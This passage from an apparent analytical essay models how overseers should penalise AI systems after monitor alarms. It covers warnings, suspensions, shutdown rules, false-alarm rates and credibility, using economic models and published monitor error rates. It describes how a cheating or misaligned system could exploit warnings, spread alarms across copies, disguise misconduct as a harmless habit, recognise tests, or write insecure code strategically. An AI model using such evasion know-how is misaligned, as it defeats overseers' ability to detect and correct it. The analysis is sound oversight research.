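In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, a chapter in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), edited by Ingram and Hong, Ostrom recalls that the low first penalties had puzzled her. She had learned from the economics of crime that the expected penalty must exceed the gain from the offence, but in many of these communities the first penalty was too low to affect that calculation. She suggests thinking of it as information. Offenders learn from it that others have noticed, and therefore that others who break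 the rule are also likely to be caught.

In these cases, mild first penalties coexisted with high compliance for centuries, but the cases don't show how much of the compliance the penalties caused. The same communities also had close monitoring, rules that users could change, and neighbours whose good opinion mattered. The 2009 chapter reports Michael Cox's review of 33 studies that tested Ostrom's eight principles for lasting institutions, one of which is graduated sanctions. Twenty-four of the studies moderately or strongly supported the principles, but they assessed them as a group. Some of Ostrom's reasons for graduated sanctions, such as resentment and a wish for understanding, concern people and may have no counterpart in an AI system.

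### Wrongful convictions and repeat offenders

Stigler suggested in 1970 that a first offence may be an accident. Economists have since studied when this or some other reason makes escalating penalties the best policy, and the answer depends heavily on the details. In Polinsky and Rubinfeld's *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, people can commit up to two offences, and the second fine can differ from the first. The model has four cases, which differ in what offenders gain. In one case it may be best to fine the second offence more heavily, in another more lightly, and in the other two the fine should stay the same.

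Wrongful convictions give a more specific reason for escalation. *Punishing repeat offenders more severely* (Chu, Hu and Huang, 2000) models courts that sometimes convict innocent people and a government that counts those mistakes as a harm to society. The best policy in the model punishes repeat offenders slightly more than first-time offenders. The argument assumes that errors become less likely as a person's convictions accumulate, so lighter first penalties spare the innocent more than the guilty.

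A two-period version of the oversight game illustrates the logic. Suppose that one overseer imposes a penalty of 1 for each alarm, and another imposes 0.5 for the first alarm and 3 for the second. The expected total penalties are as follows:

| System's behaviour | Penalties of 1 and 1 | Penalties of 0.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well in both periods | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Cheats in both periods | 0.80 | 0.80 |
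| Cheats in one period | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Escalation nearly halves the expected penalty for a well-behaved system, because the probability of two false alarms in a row is only 0.0004, and leaves it unchanged for a persistent cheater. But it also nearly halves the added penalty for a system that cheats only once. Escalation is therefore most useful against persistent offenders, and an overseer worried about a single well-chosen violation cannot move much of the penalty to the second alarm.

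### Shrinking an operation before ending it

Penalties can also reduce the scale of what an agent is allowed to run. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) studies a manager who can reduce the risk of rare but very costly accidents, such as a refinery explosion. The owner or regulator (the principal) sees accidents but not the manager's effort. Effort makes accidents less frequent, but even a careful manager will sometimes have one. The manager also has limited liability, meaning no penalty can take more than the manager has.

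The principal keeps track of one number, W, the expected value of everything the manager has been promised for the future. W serves as the manager's record, because together with the size of the firm it contains all the information about past accidents that the best contract uses:

1. While no accident occurs, W rises.
2. If W becomes high enough for the firm's size, the firm may expand, and if the good record continues the manager receives regular pay.
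3. After an accident, pay stops and W falls.
4. If too little of W is left to motivate the manager, the principal shrinks the firm.

W must fall by enough after an accident to make carelessness unprofitable. Let B be the manager's gain from neglecting safety, per unit of firm size and time, and let Δλ be the resulting increase in the accident rate. Each accident must then reduce W by at least b = B/Δλ per unit of firm size. The best contract imposes exactly this minimum, because a larger cut isn't needed for deterrence and would bring costly downsizing closer.

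The corresponding quantity in the oversight game is g/(q − p), the minimum loss per alarm of about 1.3 periods of honest deployment.

Downsizing becomes necessary when the manager has too little left to lose. Let w be the promised value per unit of firm size just before an accident. After the accident, the principal keeps a fraction of the firm equal to

(w − b)/b, or the whole firm if this is above 1.

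The rule ensures that the remaining promise can cover one more cut. Suppose w is 2.4b when an accident happens. It falls to 1.4b, and the firm keeps its full size. If w has recovered to 1.6b by the time of a second accident, it falls to 0.6b, which is too little to deter carelessness at full size. The principal therefore reduces the firm to 60 per cent of its size, which brings the promise per unit of size back up to b. If a third accident happens when w has reached only 1.3b per unit of size, the firm shrinks to 30 per cent of its remaining size, or 18 per cent of the original.

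An overseer could apply the same idea by reducing an AI system's permissions after repeated alarms. In the model, the manager of a smaller firm gains less from carelessness, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. Reducing permissions would likewise have to reduce what the system could gain by cheating. Removing harmless tasks would lower the value of deployment without reducing the temptation to cheat, and could weaken deterrence.

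The model also supports expansion after good behaviour. A larger firm gives the manager more temptation to be careless, so Biais and colleagues allow investment only after a long enough period without losses. If accidents are rare and expansion is cheap, the firm can grow without limit despite occasional setbacks. If expansion is costly, the firm eventually shrinks to nothing, so a manager who has always been careful is still punished, though more gradually.

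### When a ladder improves on a lottery

The bang-bang theorem shows that a lottery between the best and worst futures can replace any intermediate penalty, so it does not lead to graduated sanctions. In the basic oversight game, no system of graduated penalties that deters every act of cheating can do better than the lottery's 0.974.

A ladder can come close, however. Suppose the overseer only warns the system after the first n − 1 alarms and shuts it down permanently at the nth. Warnings never expire. The value of honest deployment with n alarms left before shutdown is

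1 − [δp / (1 − δ(1−p))]ⁿ,

which in the example is 1 − 0.664ⁿ.

| Shutdown at alarm number | Value of honest deployment | Average life of a well-behaved system | Average life of a system that always cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.336 | 50 periods | 2.5 periods |
| 3 | 0.707 | 150 periods | 7.5 periods |
| 5 | 0.871 | 250 periods | 12.5 periods |
| 8 | 0.962 | 400 periods | 20 periods |

All four rules deter cheating at every stage. A limit of nine alarms would not, because a system with a clean record would lose slightly too little from its first alarm to be deterred.

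Shutdown at the eighth alarm gives a well-behaved system almost the same value as the lottery, but it takes only 20 periods, instead of 183, to remove a system that always cheats. Faster removal is an advantage only if types are hidden, because under pure moral hazard the alarm record is not evidence of guilt.

Limited liability is another reason to keep a record, because the overseer has to know how much the system still has to lose. Limited liability does not by itself rule out deciding shutdowns by lottery. In the model of Biais and colleagues, everything is proportional to the size of the firm, so closing the firm with a probability of 40 per cent would have the same expected effect as shrinking it to 60 per cent of its size. Shrinking is better than a lottery if the overseer can remove the riskiest and least valuable permissions first. For instance, a coding agent that lost access to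 production servers might keep most of its usefulness while losing most of its opportunities to cause harm.

Each sanction must also leave the system with something to lose. A first penalty that removed nearly everything would weaken marginal deterrence in the same way as immediate shutdown. Under the eight-alarm rule, the system's value falls only from 0.962 to 0.943 after the first alarm, and is still 0.336 after the seventh.

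### A simulation of exclusion

*Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, by Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, compares graduated and fixed penalties in a simulation where 90 software agents try to fight their way through 60 levels of a pit. An elected leader divides the weapons, shields and potions they win. Agents who break an agreed rule about when to fight lose access to these supplies for a number of levels. Exclusion keeps equipment from agents who would waste it, but it also leaves the group with fewer members able to fight.

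The simulation tested three ways of setting the length of an exclusion:

- Fixed exclusions always lasted the same number of levels.
- Dynamic exclusions became one level longer for unusually healthy offenders and one level shorter for unusually weak ones.
- Graduated exclusions became one level longer with each repeated offence, up to a maximum.

On average over 30 runs per setting, the group got furthest with fixed exclusions when they lasted about four levels. Longer ones left too many agents without equipment, and the group died earlier. Graduated exclusions did not have this problem, and their results levelled off once the maximum reached five levels. Agents rarely received a five-level exclusion, since they first had to serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels.

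The simulation by Blackledge and colleagues supports graduated exclusion as protection against setting the maximum length too high, but not their broader conclusion that it is the best strategy. All three methods did equally well at the best length, about four levels. Graduated exclusion did better when the lengths were too long, and dynamic exclusion did better when they were too short. Protection against excessive lengths would be useful to an overseer who does not know the right length in advance. However, the simulation did not examine false accusations, so it gives no direct evidence about false alarms.

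### Whether early violations are free

The main objection to graduated sanctions is that a mild first penalty gives the system an incentive to cheat until the penalties become serious. If the first seven alarms bring only warnings, the system seems able to commit seven violations without serious consequences.

Using up a warning still hurts the system, though, because it then has fewer left to protect it against false alarms. Under the eight-alarm rule, a system that uses up its first warning loses 0.019 on the per-period scale, or about 1.9 periods of honest deployment, which is more than the 1.3 needed for deterrence. This may also help resolve Ostrom's puzzle about the first fine. An offender who pays a few pennies also loses some of the community's tolerance, which may be worth much more than the fine.

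This reply depends on false alarms being fairly common. If the monitor never gave false alarms, a system could cheat until one more alarm would shut it down, then behave well with no risk of shutdown. At a detection rate of 0.40, it could cheat for 17.5 periods on average before reaching that point. The objection is therefore strongest when the monitor is most accurate. The first penalty then has to deter cheating on its own, and in the example a two-period suspension would be enough.

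The system's patience also matters, because an unused warning is valuable mainly in the future. The overseer could wait until at most the fifth alarm before shutting the system down if δ = 0.98, and until at most the 74th if δ = 0.999. An overseer who is unsure about δ should allow fewer warnings and accept a greater loss from false alarms. Unused warnings also become worthless as a known retirement date approaches, and any other threat to the system's future deployment causes the same problem.

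Escalating penalties that always start mild are unsuitable when even a first offence would be a disaster. Penalties can depend on severity as well as repetition, so that a serious alarm skips the mild steps and leads straight to shutdown. Ostrom describes a similar danger in the Japanese village of Shiwa, where a severe drought strongly tempted farmers to break the dikes and take water. All the adult men, including the usual guards, patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency ended. The village relied on prevention because punishing someone afterwards could not have restored the water.

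Running many copies of one model could also multiply the warnings it gets. If each of 100 copies were allowed seven warnings, the model could set off 700 alarms before the overseer shut down any copy. Keeping one record for all the copies would prevent this, but a fixed limit of eight alarms would then be far too strict, because 100 well-behaved copies produce two false alarms per period on average.

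Rubinstein's comparison of alarm rates suits this situation better. A hundred copies produce 1,000 observations in ten periods, which brings the margin for bad luck below one percentage point. The calculation assumes that each copy's false alarms are independent. But copies of the same model working on similar tasks may set off the same false alarm together, and the overseer would then need a wider margin or a longer record.

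## How the false-alarm rate changes the best rule

The comparisons so far used a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Raising that rate lowers the value of every rule and requires a harsher penalty per alarm, until the rate is so high that no penalty deters cheating. The table keeps the detection rate at 0.40, the gain from cheating at 0.5 and the discount factor at 0.99.

| False-alarm rate p | Likelihood ratio L | Best value of honest deployment | Value under shutdown at the first alarm | Suspension needed per alarm | Or share of alarms ending in shutdown |
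|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.974 | 0.336 | 1.4 periods | 1.4% |
| 0.10 | 4 | 0.833 | 0.092 | 2.0 periods | 2.0% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.048 | 5.2 periods | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.167 | 0.039 | 22.5 periods | 20% |

The best value is 1 − g/(L−1), the maximum for rules that judge each period separately. The last two columns give two ways to reach it. Pooled review can exceed this maximum if the overseer keeps the alarms secret.

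### Why noise calls for harsher penalties

Deterring cheating requires a harsher penalty per alarm when the false-alarm rate p is higher. As p rises from 0.02 to 0.25, the amount by which cheating raises the probability of an alarm falls from 0.38 to 0.15. The penalty for each alarm must therefore rise from 1.3 to about 3.4 periods' worth of lost honest deployment.

The suspension has to lengthen much faster than that, because frequent suspensions also reduce the value of returning to work. At p = 0.25, a well-behaved system works for only four periods on average before the next false alarm, so it loses little from one period of suspension. The overseer has to suspend it for 22.5 periods to make the loss large enough.

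The ceiling falls to zero at L = 1.5, when the false-alarm rate is about 0.267. Under shutdown at the first alarm, a well-behaved system would last 3.75 periods on average and earn 1 in each. A cheating system would last 2.5 periods on average and earn 1.5 in each, so both would have expected total earnings of 3.75. In general, deterrence requires L to be greater than 1 + g, because cheating must raise the risk of an alarm by a larger factor than it raises earnings. With a discount factor of 0.99, deterrence fails at a slightly lower false-alarm rate, about 0.263.

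Just below that limit, only shutdown at the first alarm still deters, so milder rules lose their advantage. They help most when the monitor is moderately noisy. The best rule is worth about three times as much as shutdown at the first alarm when p is 0.02, ten times as much when p is 0.20, and four times as much when p is 0.25.

The overseer benefits more from reducing the temptation to cheat when the monitor is noisy. Halving the gain from cheating raises the best value from 0.974 to 0.987 at p = 0.02, but from 0.167 to 0.583 at p = 0.25.

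### What repeated alarms reveal

An overseer may also want to identify systems that do not respond to penalties. If one system in 100 is bad and cheats in every period, the probability that a system is bad is about 17 per cent after one alarm, 80 per cent after two in a row and 99 per cent after three in a row.

These figures support graduated sanctions. A 17 per cent chance that a system is bad may justify closer review and the removal of its most dangerous permissions. An 80 per cent chance may justify suspension, and a 99 per cent chance may justify permanent withdrawal.

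The steps should also expire. Each quiet period multiplies the odds by 0.61, so about six quiet periods cancel one alarm. A good system, which has a false alarm every 50 periods on average, would usually return to the bottom of the ladder long before its next one. Rubinstein's rule is similar because it compares the number of alarms with the length of the record. Capitaine and colleagues' cumulative test multiplies the evidence in the same way but does not require an estimate of how common bad systems are.

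When a monitor gives more false alarms, the rule should include more steps before shutdown. At a false-alarm rate of p = 0.10, the probability that a system is bad is 4 per cent after one alarm, 14 per cent after two in a row, 39 per cent after three, and 91 per cent only after five. Long runs of alarms are rare even for a system that always cheats, so most of the evidence comes from its alarm rate over time. If evidence against such a system builds up at the average pace, the probability reaches 90 per cent after about 8 periods when p is 0.02, 22 when it is 0.10, 65 when it is 0.20 and 126 when it is 0.25.

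When the false-alarm rate is 0.30 and L = 1.5, no penalty deters a gain of 0.5. The overseer can still identify a bad system after about 300 periods, but by then the system has cheated about 300 times.

### When repeated alarms mislead

This calculation assumes that a bad system cheats in every period and that false alarms are independent. If a bad system cheats in only one period out of ten, it sets off an alarm in 5.8 per cent of periods, and each alarm multiplies the odds by 2.9 instead of 20.

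False alarms may also share a cause. A harmless habit, such as encoding files before moving them, could set off the monitor repeatedly. Suppose 2.5 per cent of good systems have such a habit and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per period, while the rest have a rate of about 0.01. The average is still about 0.02, so an overseer who knew only the average would notice no difference.

| Alarms in a row | Constant cheating, independent false alarms | Cheating in one period out of ten | Constant cheating, some good systems with a harmless habit |
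|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 8% | 28% |
| 3 | 99% | 20% | 29% |

In the last column, the probability never rises above 29 per cent, no matter how many alarms follow. The alarms soon rule out good systems without the habit, but they cannot distinguish a bad system from a good one with the habit. A ladder that withdrew systems after three alarms in a row would then remove more than two good systems for each bad one.

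The overseer can reduce this problem by checking what set off each alarm and counting repeated alarms with the same harmless explanation as one. A different kind of monitor, or a task in which the habit does not occur, would give more independent evidence. But if the overseer ignores the habit altogether, a bad system may be able to disguise real misconduct as the habit.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar problem. In its example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, meaning it prefers to write insecure code once deployed. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks, regardless of the consequences, passing every test would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

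A strategic assistant could write insecure code less often. Suppose it cannot tell tests from real work, and gains only from the insecure code it writes after deployment. Its best rate is then about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37 per cent chance of passing all the tests. A pass would leave a 27 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned. If it can recognise the tests, it behaves well in all of them, and a pass is no evidence that it is aligned. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can do harm in ways the evaluator cannot tell from compliance. A misaligned assistant with this option never truly complies, and the evaluator catches it only if it also does something openly harmful.

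An existing rule shows how correlated alarms could affect a ladder of sanctions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person to decide, or ends the process if nobody is available. A single false alarm usually causes only one retry. Anthropic notes that ending the session after every block would seriously disrupt long tasks.

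Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action. If false alarms were independent, the chance of any three consecutive harmless actions all being blocked would be less than one in 15 million. But when an agent retries a blocked harmless action in a slightly different form, the classifier may block it again for the same reason, so runs of three false blocks are probably much more common than that.

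### When shutdown beats further testing

After an alarm, an overseer can shut the system down or keep it running to gather more evidence. Let b be the probability that the system is bad, H the harm from another violation, and V the value lost by permanently shutting down a good system. If a bad system would commit one more violation during the test, and the test would then settle the question, shutdown is better when

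b × H > (1 − b) × V.

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from a wrongful shutdown. A test that might give the wrong answer is worth less, which makes shutdown more attractive. If a bad system could commit several violations during the test, H should include all of them.

In the running example, V is about 97 periods of honest deployment. The table gives the harm threshold, in the same unit, above which the overseer should stop testing.

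| Independent alarms in a row | Probability that the system is bad | Harm above which shutdown is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9,600 periods |
| 1 | 17% | 480 periods |
| 2 | 80% | 24 periods |
| 3 | 99% | 1.2 periods |

Extreme harm can justify shutdown on weak evidence. If another violation would do enough harm to cancel out the value of 1,000 periods of honest work, the overseer should shut the system down after one alarm, even though it is probably innocent. This policy removes about five good systems for every bad one.

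The first row limits this argument. If the harm from a violation exceeds about 9,600 periods, the overseer should not have deployed the system in the first place. A single alarm changes the decision only when the harm is between 480 and 9,600 periods. The top of that range is L times the bottom. At p = 0.25, L is only 1.6, so an alarm from such a noisy monitor would rarely change a well-considered decision to deploy.

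The overseer can often suspend the system while gathering evidence. A good system loses about five periods of work if it is suspended for five periods, instead of the 97 it would lose if shut down permanently. After one alarm, suspending the system is better than leaving it running if another violation would do more harm than losing about 25 periods of work. The threat of severe harm is therefore a strong reason to halt a system quickly, but it justifies a permanent halt only if an inquiry is unlikely to settle the matter or the system could still cause harm while suspended.

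### How much evidence should count as an alarm

If a monitor produces a score, the overseer has to choose the threshold for an alarm. Criminal courts make a similar choice when they set a standard of evidence. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, work out the best standard when punishment is costly. In their model, the court convicts if the net evidence against a defendant exceeds a threshold, and guilty defendants usually have more evidence against them than innocent ones. People commit a crime if their gain is greater than

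(probability of a trial) × (cost of punishment to the offender) × (conviction rate of the guilty − conviction rate of the innocent).

The last bracket corresponds to q − p in the oversight game. Acquitting more guilty people lowers the first rate in the bracket, and convicting more innocent people raises the second, so both kinds of error weaken deterrence equally. Rizzolli and Saraceno credit this result to the economist Ivan Png. Deterrence is strongest at the threshold where the sum of the two error rates is smallest.

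The error-minimising threshold would be best if punishment didn't hurt the convicted person or use public resources. Because it does both, the best threshold is higher. Deterrence peaks at the error-minimising threshold, so raising the threshold slightly barely affects deterrence but means fewer punishments for both the guilty and the innocent.

For example, suppose a monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 after good behaviour and on 1.8 after cheating. The running example's error rates then correspond to a threshold of about 2.05.

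| Threshold | False-alarm rate p | Detection rate q | q − p | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.63 | 4.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.115 | 0.726 | 0.61 | 6.3 |
| 2.05 | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 20 |
| 3.0 | 0.001 | 0.115 | 0.11 | 85 |

The sum of the errors is smallest at a threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold to 1.2 removes more than a third of the false alarms but lowers q − p by only about 3 per cent. Further increases weaken deterrence much more.

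How far to raise the conviction threshold above the error-minimising level depends on the cost of punishment relative to the harm from crime. The best threshold is well above that level if punishment is expensive and the offence minor, but only slightly above it if the offence is very harmful. Rizzolli and Saraceno reach this result without assuming that convicting an innocent person is morally worse than acquitting a guilty one. Adding that assumption would raise the threshold further.

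In their model, the punishment is fixed and some crime continues. An overseer who can also increase the penalty can raise the threshold and still deter cheating, as in the argument for punishing only on the strongest evidence. An overseer limited to two-period suspensions can't raise it as far. With the scores above, those suspensions deter cheating at a threshold of 2.4 but not at 2.5.

In Rizzolli and Saraceno's model, even extreme harm never justifies an evidence threshold below the error-minimising level, because a lower threshold would weaken deterrence and increase the number of punishments. This does not necessarily rule out shutdown on weak evidence, because punishment in their model only deters, whereas shutdown also stops a bad system from acting. If stopping the system is the main purpose, a lower threshold can be right.

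In practice, the number of alarms people can review often determines the threshold for raising one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting the threshold from the scores of harmless activity alone, so that the false-alarm rate stays within a fixed limit. Because real misuse is rare, harmless activity causes nearly all the alarms and takes up nearly all of the reviewers' time. The paper describes a 2024 evaluation in which people could review only 2 per cent of the records.

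Some monitors cannot meet a given limit on false alarms. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 5 per cent of harmless records, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least those 5 per cent. To get below that rate, the overseer has to use a monitor that makes finer distinctions or add another check.

*ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies monitors for AI agents that carry out security tests, recommends two settings. One is low-cost and still catches most violations, while the other is more cautious and catches as many as possible before false alarms become overwhelming. A false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person for approval, while a missed violation goes ahead. But if people get too many approval requests, they may start approving them without looking, and the whole process would then catch fewer violations.

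### Published error rates

Developers have published figures for monitors of AI misbehaviour that measure different things. Anthropic reports how often its auto-mode classifier blocks harmless actions by Claude Code, and besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of the same feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports on a monitor that checks the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents afterwards. Anthropic also searched old transcripts for signs of internet access after a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

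| Monitor | What the percentage counts | Volume | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, first stage | Harmless actions that it flagged | 10,000 actions | 8.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode, both stages | Harmless actions that it blocked | 10,000 actions | 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode, stress test | Harmless actions that it blocked | 111 harmless actions | 19.8% |
| Codex Auto-review | Denials of actions that users had approved | A sample from March 2026 | 0.9% |
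| OpenAI's internal monitor | Moderate-severity alerts among all records | Tens of millions of records in five months | At most about 0.01% |
| Anthropic's transcript search, first stage | Flags among all transcripts | 481 million transcripts | 1.9% |

The two stages of auto mode show how much a second check can help. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first flags. Adding the second stage lowered the detection rate from about 93 per cent to 83 per cent on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried something dangerous. It also cut false alarms by about 95 per cent, so the likelihood ratio rose from 11 to about 200.

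The rate also depends on whether it is measured per reviewed action, per action or per series of actions. In one snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review because they went outside a restricted environment. The reviewer denied seven, which is about 1 per cent of the reviewed actions but 0.07 per cent of all actions. If auto mode's false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.4 per cent per action gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one in 100 harmless actions and an 87 per cent chance in 500.

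An overseer who treats a long task as one period has a much higher false-alarm rate, p, than the published rate suggests. Liu considers a rule that restricts an agent after any suspicious signal in a block of tasks. In Liu's example, half of an honest agent's tasks produce such a signal. With blocks of ten tasks, the rule would restrict 99.9 per cent of honest agents and 99.4 per cent of agents that cheat in one of the two ways Liu considers.

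The last two rows of the table give alarm rates for all activity, harmless or not, so they are upper limits on false alarms per record. In Anthropic's search, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude's review of them found the same four incidents the company already knew about. OpenAI's monitor produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests by staff, and none at the highest severity.

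Rare misconduct also makes most alarms false, even with a good monitor. With the running example's error rates, only about 2 per cent of alarms are true if one record in 1,000 contains misconduct. In a benchmark where half of the records contain misconduct, 95 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be true.

Partial coverage lowers both error rates by the same factor. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's monitors of internal activity checked every record of some kinds but only 0.2 per cent of others, including the kind that contained the report's cybersecurity incidents. A later stage filtered out false positives and sent about 50 records a week to human reviewers. In the running example, a monitor has to check at least 1.4 per cent of periods for any penalty to deter cheating, so even permanent shutdown would not deter it at 0.2 per cent.

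### What an estimated rate leaves uncertain

The error rates may change from one task to another. The stress test used maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or cancelling a job, with instructions of varying clarity. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 dangerous actions (a detection rate of 19.0 per cent) and 22 of 111 harmless ones (a false-alarm rate of 19.8 per cent). A block was no more likely after a dangerous action than after a harmless one, so no penalty based on these blocks could have deterred anything. Some of the dangerous actions never reached the classifier. Among the actions that did, the detection rate was about 30 per cent and the false-alarm rate about 32 per cent.

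The detection rate is usually harder to estimate than the false-alarm rate, because real misconduct is rare. Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent comes from 10,000 actions, so the true rate for similar actions is between about 0.3 and 0.5 per cent, allowing only for sampling error. The 83 per cent detection rate comes from just 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 91 per cent. Synthetic cases provide larger samples but may not resemble what a real system would do. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of excessive initiative, but caution that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

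Someone also has to decide which alarms were false, and people are not always reliable judges. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among the actions they were asked to approve or reject. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If an overseer counts every alarm about an approved action as false, as in the figure for Codex, the estimate of p will include some true alarms.

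The overseer can't work out the false-alarm rate from the alarm rate in normal use either. A monitor that flags 2.8 per cent of periods may have a false-alarm rate of 2.8 per cent and be watching a system that never cheats, or it may have the example's error rates and be watching a system that cheats in one period out of 50. To tell these cases apart, the overseer needs some periods in which the system is known to have behaved well, but a system that can recognise those periods might behave differently in others.

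An average rate also doesn't show how false alarms are distributed among systems. None of the published figures shows whether a few systems or tasks account for most of them, and this matters a lot when sanctions escalate with repeated alarms.

If the overseer underestimates the false-alarm rate p, a rule can fail to deter cheating. In the running example, a two-period suspension deters cheating only if p is below about 0.097. If p is really 0.20, the suspension deters cheating only when the gain is at most about 0.28, so the system cheats, and the rule suspends well-behaved systems ten times as often as the overseer expected. A five-period suspension deters cheating up to a false-alarm rate of about 0.198. If the overseer's estimate of 0.02 is right, a well-behaved system loses about 5 per cent of its value to the extra three periods.

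## Whether overseers carry out the rule they announce

Every calculation so far assumes that the overseer commits to a rule before the first period and then follows it. A real overseer decides again each time the monitor raises an alarm, and both sides gain if the overseer forgives one that is probably false. If the system foresees that the overseer will do so, the announced rule does not deter it.

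### How much follow-through deterrence needs

Suppose the overseer's benefit from honest deployment is proportional to the system's. The second column of the table shows how many periods of honest deployment both sides save when the overseer forgives one alarm and then returns to the rule. The last column shows the smallest share of alarms, chosen at random, that the overseer must punish to deter cheating in the running example.

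| Announced penalty for each alarm | Saving from forgiving one alarm | Share of alarms the overseer must punish |
|---|---|---|
| Two-period suspension | 1.9 periods | 69% |
| Five-period suspension | 4.5 periods | 28% |
| Ten-period suspension | 8.0 periods | 14% |
| Permanent shutdown | 34 periods | 1.4% |

Overseers are more tempted to waive harsh penalties than mild ones, but harsh penalties can deter even when they are carried out much less often. An overseer who announces permanent shutdown and nearly always relents is in effect imposing a small chance of shutdown, which can still deter the system if it believes the chance is real.

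That belief is hard to sustain, because rare punishment looks much like no punishment. Even an overseer who does shut systems down after 1.4 per cent of alarms has an even chance of forgiving the first 50, and a well-behaved system would take about 2,500 periods to set off that many. Until then, the system would have little evidence that the overseer ever punishes anyone. Under the two-period rule, an overseer who punishes 69 per cent of alarms forgives three in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so a system would soon notice if the overseer stopped punishing.

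The overseer also has more to lose by forgiving under a temporary rule. Suppose a single act of forgiveness convinced the system that no alarm would ever bring a penalty. It would then always cheat, and if cheating did more harm than the work was worth, the overseer would have to switch it off. Carrying out a two-period suspension leaves the overseer with prospects worth 0.943, while forgiving leaves nothing. Under permanent shutdown, the overseer is left with nothing either way, so that system's future conduct gives no reason to carry out the penalty. The government in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model keeps its interventions temporary for the same reason.

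A developer with many systems may still hold firm for the sake of the others, provided they learn what happened to the first.

### Agreements that survive renegotiation

Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would never jointly prefer to abandon it partway through. They have proposed several versions of this definition, and two of them lead to different conclusions about the oversight game.

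The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a test in 1989 for whether an agreement would survive renegotiation. It compares the futures that the agreement prescribes after different histories. If one future is worse for everyone than another, the parties will skip it and act as though the history that leads to the better one had occurred. An agreement that never prescribes such a future is weakly renegotiation-proof.

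None of the four rules passes this test when penalties hurt both sides. To deter the system, an alarm must lead to a penalty for it, which also hurts the overseer. After an alarm, both would therefore rather continue as if it hadn't happened, whether the penalty is a short suspension or a permanent shutdown.

Pearce's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (1987) takes a more lenient approach. The parties know that they need some punishment, because an agreement without any would collapse. They reject a punishment only if they could switch to another workable agreement that would never leave them in so bad a position. The test therefore depends on the lowest value that the parties can face under each rule:

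| Rule | Lowest value the parties can face |
|---|---|
| Shutdown at the first alarm | 0 |
| Shutdown lottery | 0, if the draw goes against the system |
| Seven warnings, then shutdown | 0, at the eighth alarm |
| Two-period suspension | 0.943 |
| Restriction to half value for three periods | 0.958 |
| Highest possible for a rule that deters every act of cheating | 0.960 |

Temporary restriction does best on this test, especially when it removes only part of what the system does. The parties would gain very little by switching from a two-period suspension to a better rule. All the rules that end in permanent shutdown fail badly because, at the moment of shutdown, both sides would prefer to start again under a short suspension rule, and they could do so without giving up deterrence. The lottery is weaker still because everyone knows that the alarm that led to shutdown was no more incriminating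 than dozens that the overseer ignored.

Permanent shutdown is more credible when a spare model can easily take over the work, because the overseer then loses almost nothing by retiring the flagged system and no longer shares its interest in forgiveness. Fines and other transfers have the same effect, because the overseer gains what the system loses.

Uncertainty about the system's type can also give the overseer a reason to carry out the rule. If one system in 100 is bad, an alarm is evidence that this system is bad, and the overseer may want to act on it even without having promised to. Each further independent alarm strengthens the case for shutdown. If sanctions increase with the evidence, the overseer has to do roughly what it would want to do anyway. Graduated sanctions are therefore the most credible rule when bad types are a serious possibility, while temporary restriction is the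 most credible when deterrence is the only purpose.

Renegotiation-proofness is a theoretical standard, and people may not behave as it predicts. *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* lists two implications for a repeated game in which many countries decide whether to contribute. Cooperation should increase as contributing becomes more expensive, and the number of cooperators should not depend on group size. Both contradict common sense about public goods. Failing the standard is therefore a reason to doubt that an overseer would carry out a rule, but not proof that it wouldn't.

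### When a larger penalty means fewer audits

Overseers also have to keep looking for misconduct. Automated monitoring may be cheap enough to run all the time, but a proper investigation takes staff time, and an overseer who rarely finds anything has a reason to investigate less.

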